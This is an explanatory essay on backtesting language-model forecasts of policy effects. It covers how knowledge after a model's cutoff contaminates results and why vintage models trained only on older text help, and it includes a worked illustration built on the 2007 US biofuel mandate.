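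In July 2020, Kodak announced a government loan to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs, and the next day its shares rose by as much as 318 per cent. Given only the company and that date, the model assigned "up" a probability of about 0.9999. Across the sample, the average propensity was clearly above zero in the years the training data covered, and fell almost to zero right after the December 2023 cutoff.

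The next step is to check whether the stored outcomes affect real forecasts. Gao and colleagues have the model forecast share prices from news headlines, then fit an equation of roughly this form:

actual return = a + b × forecast + c × propensity + d × (forecast × propensity)

If d is above zero, the forecasts track reality more closely where the model recalls more, which suggests that memory is helping. The estimated d was above zero. On average, a one-step rise in the model's forecast, such as from neutral to positive, went with a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher. Where the propensity was one standard deviation higher, this link was stronger by 0.067 points, or about a third. In a similar test on company investment, it was stronger by about 12 per cent. Neither pattern was statistically significant after the cutoff, but propensities were then so close to zero that there was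 little left to detect.

An examiner could ask the same kind of question about a policy, giving only its name, place and date. The full test would be harder to copy because it needs access to the model's word probabilities, and because a backtest with a few dozen policies would have far fewer data points than one using daily share prices.

Leaks can also affect the background facts in a forecast, even when the model does not recall the outcome itself. In *Total Recall?*, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), researchers at the Federal Reserve and Carnegie Mellon University, asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 for past US economic figures. Its typical error for unemployment was 0.67 percentage points in the 1940s but only 0.07 points in the 2010s. It recalled economic growth much less accurately, with a typical error of 1.07 points even in the 2010s.

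Statistical agencies revise growth figures for years after first publishing them, so a forecaster at the time would have seen only the first version. When Crane and colleagues asked the model for that version, its answers resembled a blend of about two-thirds first figure and one-third later revision. They also told the model not to use any information from after the quarter in question. Its estimates still leaned towards the next quarter's surprise, the gap between actual growth and what professional forecasters had expected. They call this preliminary evidence because the link appeared only after they controlled for current growth, recent growth and the professionals' expectations.

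A high score suggests recall only if it exceeds what a model without knowledge of the outcomes would score. Arunkumar and colleagues measured this baseline by varying the training cutoff. They asked models whether US growth was above 2 per cent in each of 100 quarters from 2000 to 2024, giving only the quarter, and compared the results with those of small vintage models, which are trained only on text written before a chosen date. Each model's score was the chance that it ranked a randomly chosen strong quarter above a randomly chosen weak one, so guessing should score 0.5.

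A vintage model with a 2011 cutoff scored 0.60 on the quarters from 2012 onwards, which it could not have known about, presumably because it had learned general associations between dates and economic conditions. A researcher who used 0.5 as the baseline might have mistaken this for memory. Seven modern models scored between 0.66 and 0.83 on all 100 quarters. Six of them clearly beat the 0.48 scored by a series of vintage models, where each question was answered by a model with a cutoff before the outcome. This is good evidence that the modern models remember which years were strong, though the test had too little data to show whether they remember individual quarters.

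Arunkumar and colleagues then checked whether this memory improved forecasts. They had the models read Federal Reserve documents and used the readings to estimate current growth. With models that could have seen the outcomes, the error ranged from 0.9 per cent larger to 3.4 per cent smaller than with the vintage series. But with 50 quarters of data, the test could reliably detect only improvements of about 9 per cent or more. A policy backtest with 40 or 50 cases would probably have the same problem, so similar scores from a contaminated model and a clean one would not show that contamination was harmless.

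### Telling the model to ignore what it knows

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and say whether quarterly US growth would exceed 2.5 per cent. It was right 97.6 per cent of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0 per cent for later quarters covered by its training data. For quarters after its training data ended, it was right 40 per cent of the time.

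Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested the instruction to feign ignorance on nine models and 477 Metaculus questions. Some questions had resolved before every model's cutoff, and the rest resolved after every cutoff. If the instruction worked, the models should have done equally well on both sets. They did much better on the older questions, and the instruction closed only 48 per cent of the gap. Metaculus users scored 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones, so the older ones were not much easier.

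A comparison of two models supports the same conclusion. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered most of that period, had a Brier score of 0.136 (lower is better). GPT-5.1, with a September 2024 cutoff, scored 0.204. On questions that neither model could have seen in training, GPT-5.1 scored slightly better.

Reading the model's reasoning doesn't reliably expose the leak. Li and colleagues found that 98.8 per cent of the written reasoning from models trained to reason at length contained no reference to later events, yet the instruction left a larger gap in these models than in the others. The instruction closed 91 per cent of the gap on business questions but only 33 per cent on politics and geopolitics, which are closer to what a policy backtest would cover.

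A model might forecast an event correctly without remembering it. In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduced this ambiguity by asking for the exact dates of events that people could not have predicted, such as disasters. They first confirmed that the model could give the date, then told it to assume that the event was still a week, a month or a year away, so the only acceptable response was to decline. Across this and three other tasks, leaks of later knowledge persisted in GPT, Gemini and Claude models under five prompting methods, including one that had the model check its own answer.

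In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) tested whether models follow an instruction to ignore later knowledge, without needing to know whether any forecast was right. They gave a model figures for US interest rates, growth and inflation in a month such as May 2005, and told it to use no other knowledge from after May 2002. One version of the request gave the true date, and the other presented the same figures as if they came from early 2030. A model that followed the instruction should have produced the same range of forecasts for both. They repeated this for 80 dates, with 100 forecasts for each version, and all three models they tested failed for all three economic measures. The forecasts mostly changed much less when both dates were after the models' knowledge cutoff, which suggests that the models weren't simply reacting to any change of date.

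They also describe a bias that would remain even if knowing the outcome had no effect on a model's forecasts. A model's training data covers the world of 2005 in great detail, with speeches, reports and details of economic policy that the examiner never supplied. It has much less of this background for the months after the model's release. A backtest can therefore overstate how well a planner will do on a new policy.

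Further training to make a model forget does not resolve the original objection. Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that nobody can tell whether this training erased the knowledge or only stopped the model from revealing it unless they examine what was removed.

### Hiding names, using recent events and freezing the archive

Masking removes the names, dates and numbers that might trigger recall. Lopez-Lira and colleagues masked transcripts of calls between company managers and investors. GPT-4o correctly identified the furniture company Ethan Allen and the first quarter of 2018 from a transcript that still mentioned production delays, a large order and a change in tax law. It identified the company in every masked call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and for Apple it also gave the right quarter and year 93.2 per cent of the time.

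Policies may be even harder to disguise. A model would probably recognize a driving ban based on the last digit of the license plate without being told the city. Removing that detail would make the policy harder to recognize, but an analyst needs it to judge how drivers will respond. If the model then did badly, the cause could be poor judgment or missing information. Memory does not always raise a score, however. Lopez-Lira and colleagues cite a study in which anonymized headlines produced better forecasts than the originals, even for dates within the training period. General knowledge about the companies had probably distracted the model.

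Testing a model only on events after its training cutoff is much safer, and researchers have tested predictions of trial results this way. The main weakness is that few such events exist for a new model. Lopez-Lira and colleagues warn against using a small sample of them to reassure readers about a larger contaminated test, because a small sample may not distinguish skill from memory.

A test of ten years of foresight needs a model whose knowledge stops when the policy begins. Suppose a government adopted a policy in 2016, its ten-year results came out in 2026, and the model's training data ends in 2025. The model has not seen the final result, but it may have read nine years of interim reports. If so, its forecast covers only about one year.

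Frozen document collections solve the search problem by fixing what the model can read. For *HINDCAST*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) built one from about 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments written between January 2024 and January 2026. They tested models on 216 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, and let each model read only posts and comments written before a chosen date. The market price on that date provides a human forecast made before the outcome.

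Access to the archive improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models. The best result came from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, whose score fell from 0.234 to 0.179. But the archive made forecasts worse on some topics, especially entertainment. Many of the entertainment questions were about whether a song would top the charts, and the models treated fans' excitement as evidence that it would.

The archive controls only what a model reads during the test, not what it remembers from training. Ye and colleagues avoided this problem by using models that predated the events, so the same questions will not be safe for newer models. Their choice of questions still introduced some hindsight. An automated check was given each outcome and searched the archive for evidence supporting it, and they kept only questions with strong evidence. This probably makes the archive look more useful than it would be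 for questions chosen in advance. The median time between the chosen date and the market's close was 23 days, so the results provide little evidence about long horizons. Someone could build a similar archive of newspapers and official reports from 1995, but they would need to test a model trained on nothing later.

### A test on 40 famous policies

*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* shows how these problems affect a test on real policies. Its 40 cases cover 11 countries and include minimum wage rises, health insurance and gun laws. Each case needed a peer-reviewed study that used a credible method, found a clear result and was prominent enough that the models had probably seen it in training. Four models answered every case ten times under each of five prompts, and 79.6 per cent of the 8,000 answers were correct.

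That figure cannot be read as a measure of foresight. The models received the policy, the country, the year and the outcome to consider, but no data or documents from the time. This prompt is close to the question that Gao and colleagues use to detect memory, except that the models could not answer "unknown".

The score is also less impressive than it looks. Fourteen cases asked a yes-or-no question, and the correct answer was "no" every time. The models got 98.7 per cent of these right, while a rule that always said "no" would have got them all. The other 26 asked whether the outcome would have increased, decreased or not changed significantly without the policy. There the models were right 69.3 per cent of the time. "Decrease" was correct in 14 of the 26, so someone who always answered "no" or "decrease" would have scored 70 per cent on the whole benchmark. That beats one of the four models:

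| Cases | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 cases | 67.6% | 74.7% | 79.8% | 96.3% |
| 26 direction cases | 51.7% | 61.7% | 69.6% | 94.3% |
| 8 counter-intuitive direction cases | 43.2% | 64.8% | 73.5% | 94.5% |

The wording of the prompt affected accuracy even more than the choice of model did. Accuracy across the four models was 96.1 per cent with instructions to give a structured list of causes before the answer, but 57.1 per cent when the prompt included a statement that some analysts believed the policy had no effect.

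On the benchmark's direction questions, models were right in 68.2 per cent of answers on obvious cases and 69 per cent on counter-intuitive ones. The benchmark's main claim is that models struggle when a policy's effect is counter-intuitive, but if that were the main obstacle, the obvious cases should have been much easier. The claim does fit one of the hardest cases, a study of Israeli daycare centers where parents came late more often after the centers began to fine them. Models got this right only 39 per cent of the time.

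The question's wording may explain some of the errors. It asks what would have happened without the policy, so the correct answer for the daycare fines is that lateness would have decreased. A model could recall that the fines increased lateness and still answer "increase" by mistake. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 26.7 percentage points on cases with an obvious direction but only 13.8 points on counter-intuitive ones, which is better evidence for the main claim. Even so, GPT-5.2 did about as well on the counter-intuitive cases as on the rest, so not all models have this weakness.

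*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* also argues that the models were not simply recalling results from training, because they did no better on heavily cited studies. But all 40 cases were chosen to be well known, so even the less cited ones may have appeared often in the training data. And a model that gives a wrong answer under one prompt may still have stored the right answer.

The benchmark doesn't compare models with policy experts. Three annotators with backgrounds in economics, statistics and medicine answered the cases, mainly to check which results were intuitive, and got 25 or 26 of the 40 right. GPT-5.2 did far better, but this may be because its training data included the studies. The annotators may have known some of the results too. Experts recruited now would probably recognize many of these policies, so comparing them with the model would test who remembers the literature better.

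## Models trained only on text from before a chosen date

If a model is trained only on text from 1995 or earlier, its training data cannot include the later effects of a law passed that year. The AI researcher Owain Evans called such models "vintage" in the talk *Vintage Large Language Models* and proposed using them to backtest AI forecasting methods. In one of Evans's examples, a model trained on text up to 2019 is given early evidence about the COVID-19 pandemic and forecasts what happens next. A policy test could similarly give the model the documents that officials had when they adopted the policy.

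Training a model only on text from before a chosen date is the strictest control on contamination. If the training data contains no later text, the model has no stored outcomes to forget or ignore, unlike the models that Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested.

### Keeping later knowledge out

Training such a model first requires dating the text, which is fairly easy for recent years because web archives record when they copied each page. *DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used these dates to sort web pages into twelve yearly collections. A page copied in 2015 may contain text from the 1990s, but it cannot contain anything from 2016.

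Older text comes mostly from scanned books and newspapers, whose recorded dates can be wrong. Daniel Göttlich, who leads work on the Ranke-4B family of historical models, wrote on Hacker News (2025) that his team drops documents with doubtful dates and assumes the latest date when several are possible. Libraries also add their own material to books, and in *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) removed ownership stamps, catalog numbers, donor notes and web addresses from their scans.

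A model trained this way can only continue a piece of text. Teaching it to answer questions takes a second stage, instruction tuning, which normally uses examples written by people today or by other AI models. Those examples would bring later knowledge back in. To avoid this, He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, used GPT-4.1 to screen modern examples and kept about 425,000 that it classified, with maximum confidence, as containing nothing from after 1999.

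Luo and colleagues were stricter, building each answer from a passage published before their cutoff and allowing only words from that passage and a short list of connecting words such as "the" and "this". A program rejected any answer that broke this rule. Yan and colleagues applied a similar rule to each year's web pages.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) took their first training examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then used one current Claude model to grade the answers and another to hold practice conversations, and they acknowledge that this made the model's behavior more modern. An earlier version spoke in listicles after this training. For a test of foresight, a modern style matters less than modern facts, but a grader trained on later text could also favor answers that match what happened.

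### The main models

Historical models have cutoffs many decades ago, while economists have built series with a separate model for each year or month. Talkie, from Levine and colleagues, was the largest historical model they knew of when they released it in April 2026. Luo and colleagues built TypewriterLM, which has a 1913 cutoff. Ranke-4B comes from researchers at the University of Zurich, and daily.dev, a news site for programmers, lists five cutoffs for it. Among the economists' models, *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) introduced ChronoGPT, and Yan and colleagues built DatedGPT. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Kelly, Malamud and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest of these series. The table gives training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

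| Model | Parameters | Training text (tokens) | Cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion | end of 1930 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion | 1913 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion | 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939, 1946 |
| ChronoGPT | about 1.5 billion | 70 billion | yearly, 1999 to 2024 |
| DatedGPT | 1.3 billion | about 100 billion per model | yearly, 2013 to 2024 |
| Kelly and colleagues' series | up to 4 billion | up to 1 trillion | monthly, 2013 to 2024 |

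The yearly and monthly models suit policy tests best. A model with a 2013 cutoff could forecast the effects of a policy adopted in 2014, and an examiner could now check ten years of results. It is harder to find a model whose cutoff matches the date of existing human forecasts. A model with a 1997 cutoff could answer the nuclear and border questions that Tetlock's forecasters answered that year, and the two sets of forecasts could be compared directly over 25 years. The 1999 version of ChronoGPT has the closest cutoff, but its training text covers the period of Pakistan's 1998 nuclear tests, one of the few changes those forecasters had to foresee.

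### Leaks that got past the filters

Every large historical model examined so far has contained some information from after its cutoff date. Luo and colleagues report that a small model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 produced the phrase "Digitized by Google". Levine and colleagues found that an earlier version of talkie contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal laws, both after its 1930 cutoff. The released version contains some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such facts can enter the training text through misdated documents, or through introductions and footnotes that editors added to old books. Newer AI-based transcription tools also sometimes insert modern facts into old pages.

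Luo and colleagues traced two leaks of later information into their model, TypewriterLM, to library catalogs. A catalog may list a journal under the year it began, so a volume printed decades later can pass a filter with a 1913 cutoff. TypewriterLM had learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918, probably from a US government series on mineral resources that began in 1882. An earlier version generated a description of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably from the journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789.

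To measure how common leaks were, Luo and colleagues asked several models about 1,744 historical events that a current Gemini model could describe and date. Under the strict standard, an answer had to give the right year and a correct detail that was not in the question. The chat version of talkie met this standard for 34.5 per cent of events before its cutoff and for none after it. When the year was not required, it succeeded on 53.3 per cent of earlier events and 0.9 per cent of later ones. The better of TypewriterLM's two chat versions met the strict standard for 6.2 per cent of earlier events and 0.1 per cent of later ones.

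These average rates are low, but the rate for text about a particular policy could be higher. Luo and colleagues found their leaks in long-running government publications, which are also where a policy's results would appear. Before testing a model on a policy, an examiner should search the training text for that policy by name.

A weak model can also pass a leak test because it recalls little. He and colleagues gave each yearly version of ChronoGPT-Instruct, the question-answering form of ChronoGPT, a list of three successive US presidents and asked it for the next one. No version correctly named a president elected after its cutoff. But all ten versions with cutoffs from 2015 to 2024 named George W. Bush instead of Barack Obama as the winner in 2008, so their failure to name later presidents is weak evidence that their training text contained nothing from after the cutoff.

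Even if every document were dated correctly, the training text would still contain some hindsight. Evans points out that what people preserve depends on what they later care about, and calls this a "shadow of the future" on old text. Archives, like search rankings, could therefore favor warnings that later came true.

### What "surprise" measures

The best-known result on vintage models and the future concerns talkie's surprise at later events. Levine and colleagues took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* and calculated how improbable talkie found the text of each one. Surprise here has a technical meaning. If a model assigns probability p to a description that is n bytes long (a byte is roughly one letter of English), then

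surprise = −log₂(p) / n

A 60-byte description with a probability of 2⁻⁶⁰ scores 1 bit per byte. If its probability were 2⁻⁹⁶, it would score 1.6.

Talkie's average surprise rose for events after 1930, most steeply for the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off. Luo and colleagues found a similar increase with 2,344 events from Wikipedia timelines. Talkie averaged 1.14 bits per byte for events before its cutoff and about 1.6 for those after it, while TypewriterLM's average rose from 1.24 to about 1.6. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which has a 2023 cutoff, showed no such rise over the same period.

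This is good evidence that the cutoffs work, but it doesn't measure foresight. Descriptions of the 1960s may mention astronauts, or countries that did not exist in 1930. Talkie would assign those words a low probability even if it had predicted something like the event. The leveling off might only mean that the vocabulary had stopped getting more unusual by 1930 standards.

Wording can greatly affect a model's score. Luo and colleagues had a Claude model rewrite multiple-choice questions about everyday situations in 19th-century prose, keeping the difficulty about the same. TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36 to 40 per cent, while the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3-4B fell from 66 to 54 per cent. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, found that modern models could do worse than guessing when scored by the probability they assigned to authentic period answers, because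 they assigned higher probabilities to modern phrasing.

A test of policy forecasting also needs alternative outcomes. The description of an event already includes what happened, so the model never has to choose between outcomes, give the probability of one by a certain date or estimate what a policy changed. An examiner could come closer to testing these skills by writing two nearly identical statements, one that a law raised employment and the other that it lowered it. If the model gives them probabilities a and b, then a / (a + b) is a forecast that the first is true, which the examiner can grade with a Brier score. Levine and colleagues call their test an early attempt, and plan to measure how forecasting improves with model size and declines over longer horizons.

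### Forecasts of share prices

Economists have tested vintage models' forecasts, mostly of share prices. Yan and colleagues had DatedGPT rate 61,290 company headlines from 2014 to 2024 as good, bad or neutral for the share price. They rated each headline with the previous year's model, which could not have read about the result. A rating one standard deviation higher went with a next-day return 0.283 percentage points higher. When the 2024 model rated all the headlines, the difference was 0.330 percentage points.

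Yan and colleagues also split the 2024 model's rating into the clean model's rating and the difference between the two. The difference also predicted returns, by 0.264 percentage points per standard deviation, which suggests that exposure to later text helped. The 2024 model is also slightly better at general language tasks, but they think differences in the quality of the training text are unlikely to explain the result.

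He and colleagues made a similar comparison using the Sharpe ratio, which measures a portfolio's return relative to how much that return fluctuates. Trading on ChronoGPT-Instruct's ratings gave a ratio of 0.95, against 1.76 for an ordinary model. They conclude that at least 54 per cent of the apparent ability to predict returns remains without leaks. The figure is a minimum because some of the gap may come from ChronoGPT-Instruct being a weaker model.

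Both studies show that a clean model can still have real forecasting ability. But the models forecast returns one day ahead, and judging whether a headline is good news requires little of the reasoning needed to foresee how people will respond to a policy over ten years.

### Clean data, weak models

Models trained only on text from before a chosen date are far less capable than current AI planners. Talkie scores 50 per cent on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-2 XL from 2019, which has roughly an eighth as many parameters. On *Chronologic*'s knowledge questions, the chat version of talkie scored 22.6, against 98.2 for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, though the Gemini model was presumably also trained on what later historians wrote about the period. The 1999 version of ChronoGPT-Instruct won only 12.6 per cent of comparisons with a Qwen model of similar size trained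 on about 31 times as much text.

Kelly and colleagues narrowed this gap by training larger models on more text. Their models came close to two ordinary models, Gemma-3-4B and LLaMA-7B, on tests of common sense and language, but remained behind on several tasks. Both ordinary models are very small by current standards.

If a vintage model fails to foresee that a driving ban will lead people to buy second cars, the effect may have been unforeseeable from the text of the time, or the model may be too weak to work it out. If the model succeeds, that is evidence that the text contained enough to predict the effect, but it doesn't show how often a frontier system would succeed or whether that system would beat human analysts.

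Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of talkie with the same architecture and the same amount of computation, but on recent web pages. Comparing the two could help show whether talkie fails because it is a weaker model or because it lacks information. Talkie did worse than its twin on average. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two did about equally well on language understanding and arithmetic.

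If the twin got a policy question wrong even though its training text described the outcome, the model's size would be a likely reason for talkie's failure too. A correct answer would be less informative, because the twin might have remembered the outcome or learned more from better text. An examiner could also compare the twin with a frontier model on events after both their cutoffs to estimate how much size and newer training methods add.

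Researchers could also put the same policy questions to vintage models of increasing size, all trained on text with the same cutoff. Steady improvement with size would suggest that small models' failures understate what a larger one could do. So far Levine and colleagues have done this for computer programming. Vintage models shown a few examples of Python code slowly got better at writing new programs as model size increased, although every correct program was a single simple line or a small change to an example. Extending such a trend to frontier models would be risky because all vintage models are much smaller.

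### How much old text is left

There may be too little text for vintage models to get that far. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Evans suggests that a leading model might need 50 trillion words, and estimates that training one would cost more than $200 million. Luo and colleagues had so little text that they trained their model on all of it about two and a half times. Nearly 98 per cent of that text came from Harvard's library, so it covers the United States and Britain much better than anywhere else.

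Poor scanning makes the shortage worse. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, training on conventional machine transcriptions was only 30 per cent as efficient as training on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised the efficiency to about 70 per cent. Levine and colleagues are also developing a transcription system for old print.

Evans proposes training a first model on clean old text and using it to write variations of real documents, which would then train a larger model. This would provide more training text without using a modern model, but it would add no new facts about the period. A developer could save money on models with recent cutoffs by training one model on text up to 2021, then continuing to train one copy on the same text and another on text from later years.

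The losses may matter less for policy work than the totals suggest. Evans notes that much of the best material from 1990 or even 1900 survives, including scientific papers, encyclopedias and key statistics, while the missing text is mostly casual conversation of the kind now found on social media. But casual conversation is also where people might mention plans to get round a new rule. And some practical knowledge was never written down, so an analyst of the time could have drawn on experience that no vintage model can learn.

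## A worked test on a past policy: the US biofuel mandate of 2007

Even if the model knows nothing of later events, the test requires a policy to forecast, a human forecast to compare with the model's, and a record of what happened. The examiner's choice of each can determine whether the model or the human analysts score better. The US biofuel mandate of 2007 is a useful example because officials published a detailed forecast of its effects, and researchers have argued about its actual effects ever since. The test described here is an illustration, and nobody has run it.

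### What the law required and what officials expected

The Renewable Fuel Standard makes companies that refine or import gasoline and diesel blend in fuel from crops and other renewable sources. Congress created it in 2005 and expanded it in December 2007, raising the required total from 9 billion gallons in 2008 to 36 billion in 2022. Corn ethanol could supply no more than 15 billion gallons of the 2022 total. The law reserved another 16 billion for cellulosic fuel, made from inedible plant material such as stalks, wood and grass, although no industry yet existed to produce it. Corn ethanol from new factories also had to cause at least 20 per cent less greenhouse gas than gasoline, counting emissions from the farm to the exhaust pipe and from changes in land use.

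The EPA issued the detailed regulations in February 2010, along with a forecast for 2022. EPA (2010) expected the extra biofuel to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 138 million metric tons, raise net farm income by $13 billion and add $10 per person to the cost of food. It also expected up to 245 premature deaths from air pollution.

Lade, Lin and Smith write in *Ex Post Costs and RIN Prices Under the Renewable Fuel Standard* that this forecast assumed companies would make every investment in plants, pumps and vehicles needed to use the mandated 36 billion gallons in 2022. They argue that the agency overlooked possible delays in cellulosic fuel and understated how uncertain oil and biofuel prices were. It also overlooked the "blend wall", a limit on ethanol sales that arose because few cars or filling stations could handle gasoline with more than 10 per cent ethanol.

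EPA knew that cellulosic fuel was behind schedule. The law called for 100 million gallons in 2010, and the agency cut this to 6.5 million. But it also said that a number of companies appeared ready to expand production over the next several years.

The best-known outside warning came from Searchinger and colleagues, who argued in 2008 that turning American corn into ethanol would lead farmers around the world to clear land for replacement crops. They estimated the resulting emissions at 107 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per megajoule of fuel, according to *US biofuel production and policy*, a later study of land use in Malaysia and Indonesia. Gasoline causes about 93 grams in total, so on this estimate ethanol was worse even before counting the emissions from making it. Hertel and colleagues responded that the estimate was too high because it ignored rising crop yields and other market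 adjustments.

### What later studies found

The least disputed outcome is that the mandate fell far short of its target. Gerveni, Hubbs and colleagues explain in *The Biofuels Blueprint* (2026) that use of renewable fuel reached only 20 billion gallons in 2022, mainly because producers never managed to make cellulosic fuel on a large scale. They estimate that complying with the mandate cost an inflation-adjusted $252.1 billion from 2011 to 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *The Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS)* (2025) adds that volumes were below the law's totals every year from 2014 to 2022, and that the EPA repeatedly used its power to lower the requirement.

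The effects on prices and land are much harder to establish, because ethanol production would have grown somewhat without the 2007 law. Lark, Hendricks and colleagues (2022), in *Environmental outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard*, estimated what would have happened if only the weaker 2005 mandate had applied. They found that the expanded mandate raised corn prices by about 31 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 70 per cent. Farmers responded by planting 8.7 per cent more corn, and by 2016 they had 2.1 million more hectares under crops than they would have had otherwise. They also used more fertilizer, and about 5 per cent more nitrate leached from farmland.

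Plowing up grassland releases carbon from the soil. Lark and colleagues estimated that changes in US land use added 38.7 grams of emissions per megajoule of ethanol, while EPA had expected them to subtract 3.8 grams. EPA's total for corn ethanol was 73.2 grams per megajoule. Replacing its land-use figure with the new one gives 73.2 + 3.8 + 38.7 = 115.7 grams. This changes ethanol's emissions from 21 per cent below gasoline's to 24 per cent above them.

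Other researchers dispute nearly every step of this. Alarcon Falconi, Kazemiparkouhi and colleagues (2022), in *Inconsistencies in domestic land use change study*, object that the price estimate comes from 2006 to 2010, the only five-year period since 2006 in which corn prices and ethanol use rose together. From 2006 to 2021, the correlation between the two was only 0.13. They also note that prices in the scenario without the expansion were below farmers' full production costs in eight of 11 years.

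In *Reply to Falconi et al*, Lark, Hendricks and colleagues (2022) answer that they modeled the causes of corn prices instead of comparing prices before and after the law. They also say that their scenario prices covered farmers' operating costs, the costs that matter when farmers decide whether to plant. The point about correlation is fairly weak evidence against them, since oil prices and harvests could hide a real effect of ethanol.

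A more serious challenge is that the law may have caused little of the growth in ethanol. Taheripour, Baumes and Tyner (2022), in *Economic Impacts of the U.S. Renewable Fuel Standard*, attribute most ethanol production before 2012 to government incentives and market conditions such as high oil prices. Companies that blend too little biofuel can buy credits from others. Ethanol credits were cheap through 2011, which suggests that the mandate was forcing little extra blending. Taheripour and colleagues find that biofuels raised real crop prices by 1.1 to 5.5 per cent between 2004 and 2011, and that the mandate accounted for only a tenth of this increase. Cheap credits don't prove that the mandate had no effect, however, and Taheripour and colleagues accept that a guaranteed market encouraged companies to build ethanol plants.

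The estimate of soil carbon is also in doubt. Much of the new cropland came from a federal program that pays farmers to take land out of production, usually for 10 to 15 years. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) argues that such land cannot lose more carbon than it gained while in the program. According to USDA's *Review of Recent PNAS Publication on GHG Impacts of Corn Ethanol* (2022), the estimates by Lark and colleagues imply that each acre had gained 4.85 metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent a year for 15 years, compared with USDA's own figure of about 0.4. In their reply to Alarcon Falconi, Lark and colleagues say that some earlier studies probably underestimated emissions per hectare. Both sides therefore see carbon per hectare as a main source of their disagreement.

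In its first two reports to Congress, EPA could not separate the mandate's effects from those of the wider biofuel industry. In the third, *Biofuels and the Environment* (2025), it concluded that the mandate had modestly increased biofuel production and so had done modest harm to the environment. The agriculture secretary, Tom Vilsack, complained of "critical omissions", according to Biofuels Digest's *EPA publishes third RFS impact report but USDA disagrees with assessment* (2025). More than 18 years after the law passed, *The Future of Biofuels* (Lohawala, McCormack and colleagues, 2026) describes continuing debate about how biofuel policy affects emissions.

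### Choosing policies by a rule

An examiner who chose the biofuel mandate today would probably choose it because it disappointed people. A test made up of such cases rewards pessimism. A planner that predicts every policy will backfire would be right about every famous failure, but if only one policy in ten backfires, it would be wrong about nine in ten policies overall.

The examiner should therefore decide how to select policies before looking at outcomes. For example, US agencies in the 2000s had to estimate the costs and benefits of any rule likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. An examiner could list every such rule from 2000 to 2012, draw some at random and publish the list before collecting any forecasts. The sample would include successes and rules with little effect, so a planner would lose credit for false alarms.

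Including only rules that someone has already evaluated could bring hindsight back into the selection, because researchers may be more likely to study rules that caused controversy or produced convenient data. A better test would pay for evaluations of the sampled rules that lack them. This would be expensive, and for some rules the necessary data will not exist. The examiner should report how many rules were dropped because of missing data.

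The number of policies matters more than the number of effects. More ethanol means higher corn prices, more land under corn and more fertilizer in rivers, so a dozen effects of one mandate provide far fewer than a dozen independent tests. Suppose the examiner only counts the policies on which the planner beats the human forecast. If the planner's true success rate is 75 per cent, the examiner needs about 30 policies for an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result. If the true rate is 60 per cent, the examiner needs about 200. The biofuel case alone could show that a test is workable, but not which side has better foresight.

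### Dating the file

Both sides should work only from documents that existed when the decision was made, but the biofuel mandate involved two decisions. Congress passed the law in December 2007, and EPA issued its regulations in February 2010. Searchinger and colleagues published their warning between the two.

With the 2007 date, a planner would have to think of the effect on land without that paper. Comparing the planner with EPA's 2010 forecast would be unfair, because EPA's staff had two more years of evidence. With the 2010 date, both sides could have read the paper's warning, so repeating it would show little originality. The illustration uses the end of January 2010 because the best human forecast dates from the following month. The examiner should score effects already named in the file separately from new ones.

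The choice of documents can also reveal the outcome. Someone who knows about the blend wall may include an obscure engineering report that warned of it. The examiner could instead take everything in the regulation's public docket, where EPA collected comments and supporting studies. The examiner could then add newspaper and journal articles found with search terms chosen in advance. Any statistics should come from the versions available at the time. Oil price projections, for example, changed a lot between 2007 and 2009, and Lade and colleagues note that EPA used the 2007 projections in one part of its analysis and the 2009 ones in another.

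The file has to exclude EPA's final analysis, or the planner could copy it. Whether to include earlier drafts is harder to decide. Outside reviewers had commented on the agency's emissions method by August 2009, and their reports reveal a lot about EPA's reasoning. If the planner sees these documents, the examiner should measure how much the planner's forecast improves on the draft forecast.

The planner must also be a vintage model from before the decision, because current models were trained on text about the mandate's results. A version of ChronoGPT with a 2009 cutoff is one candidate, but it is small and probably too weak to make good use of thousands of pages of evidence. For now, this is the biggest practical obstacle to running the test.

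### Why the human forecasts must come from the archive

Today's analysts cannot take the same test, because people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of a little-known 19th-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who were told that a particular outcome had occurred gave it a higher probability than people who were not told the ending, even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they did not know.

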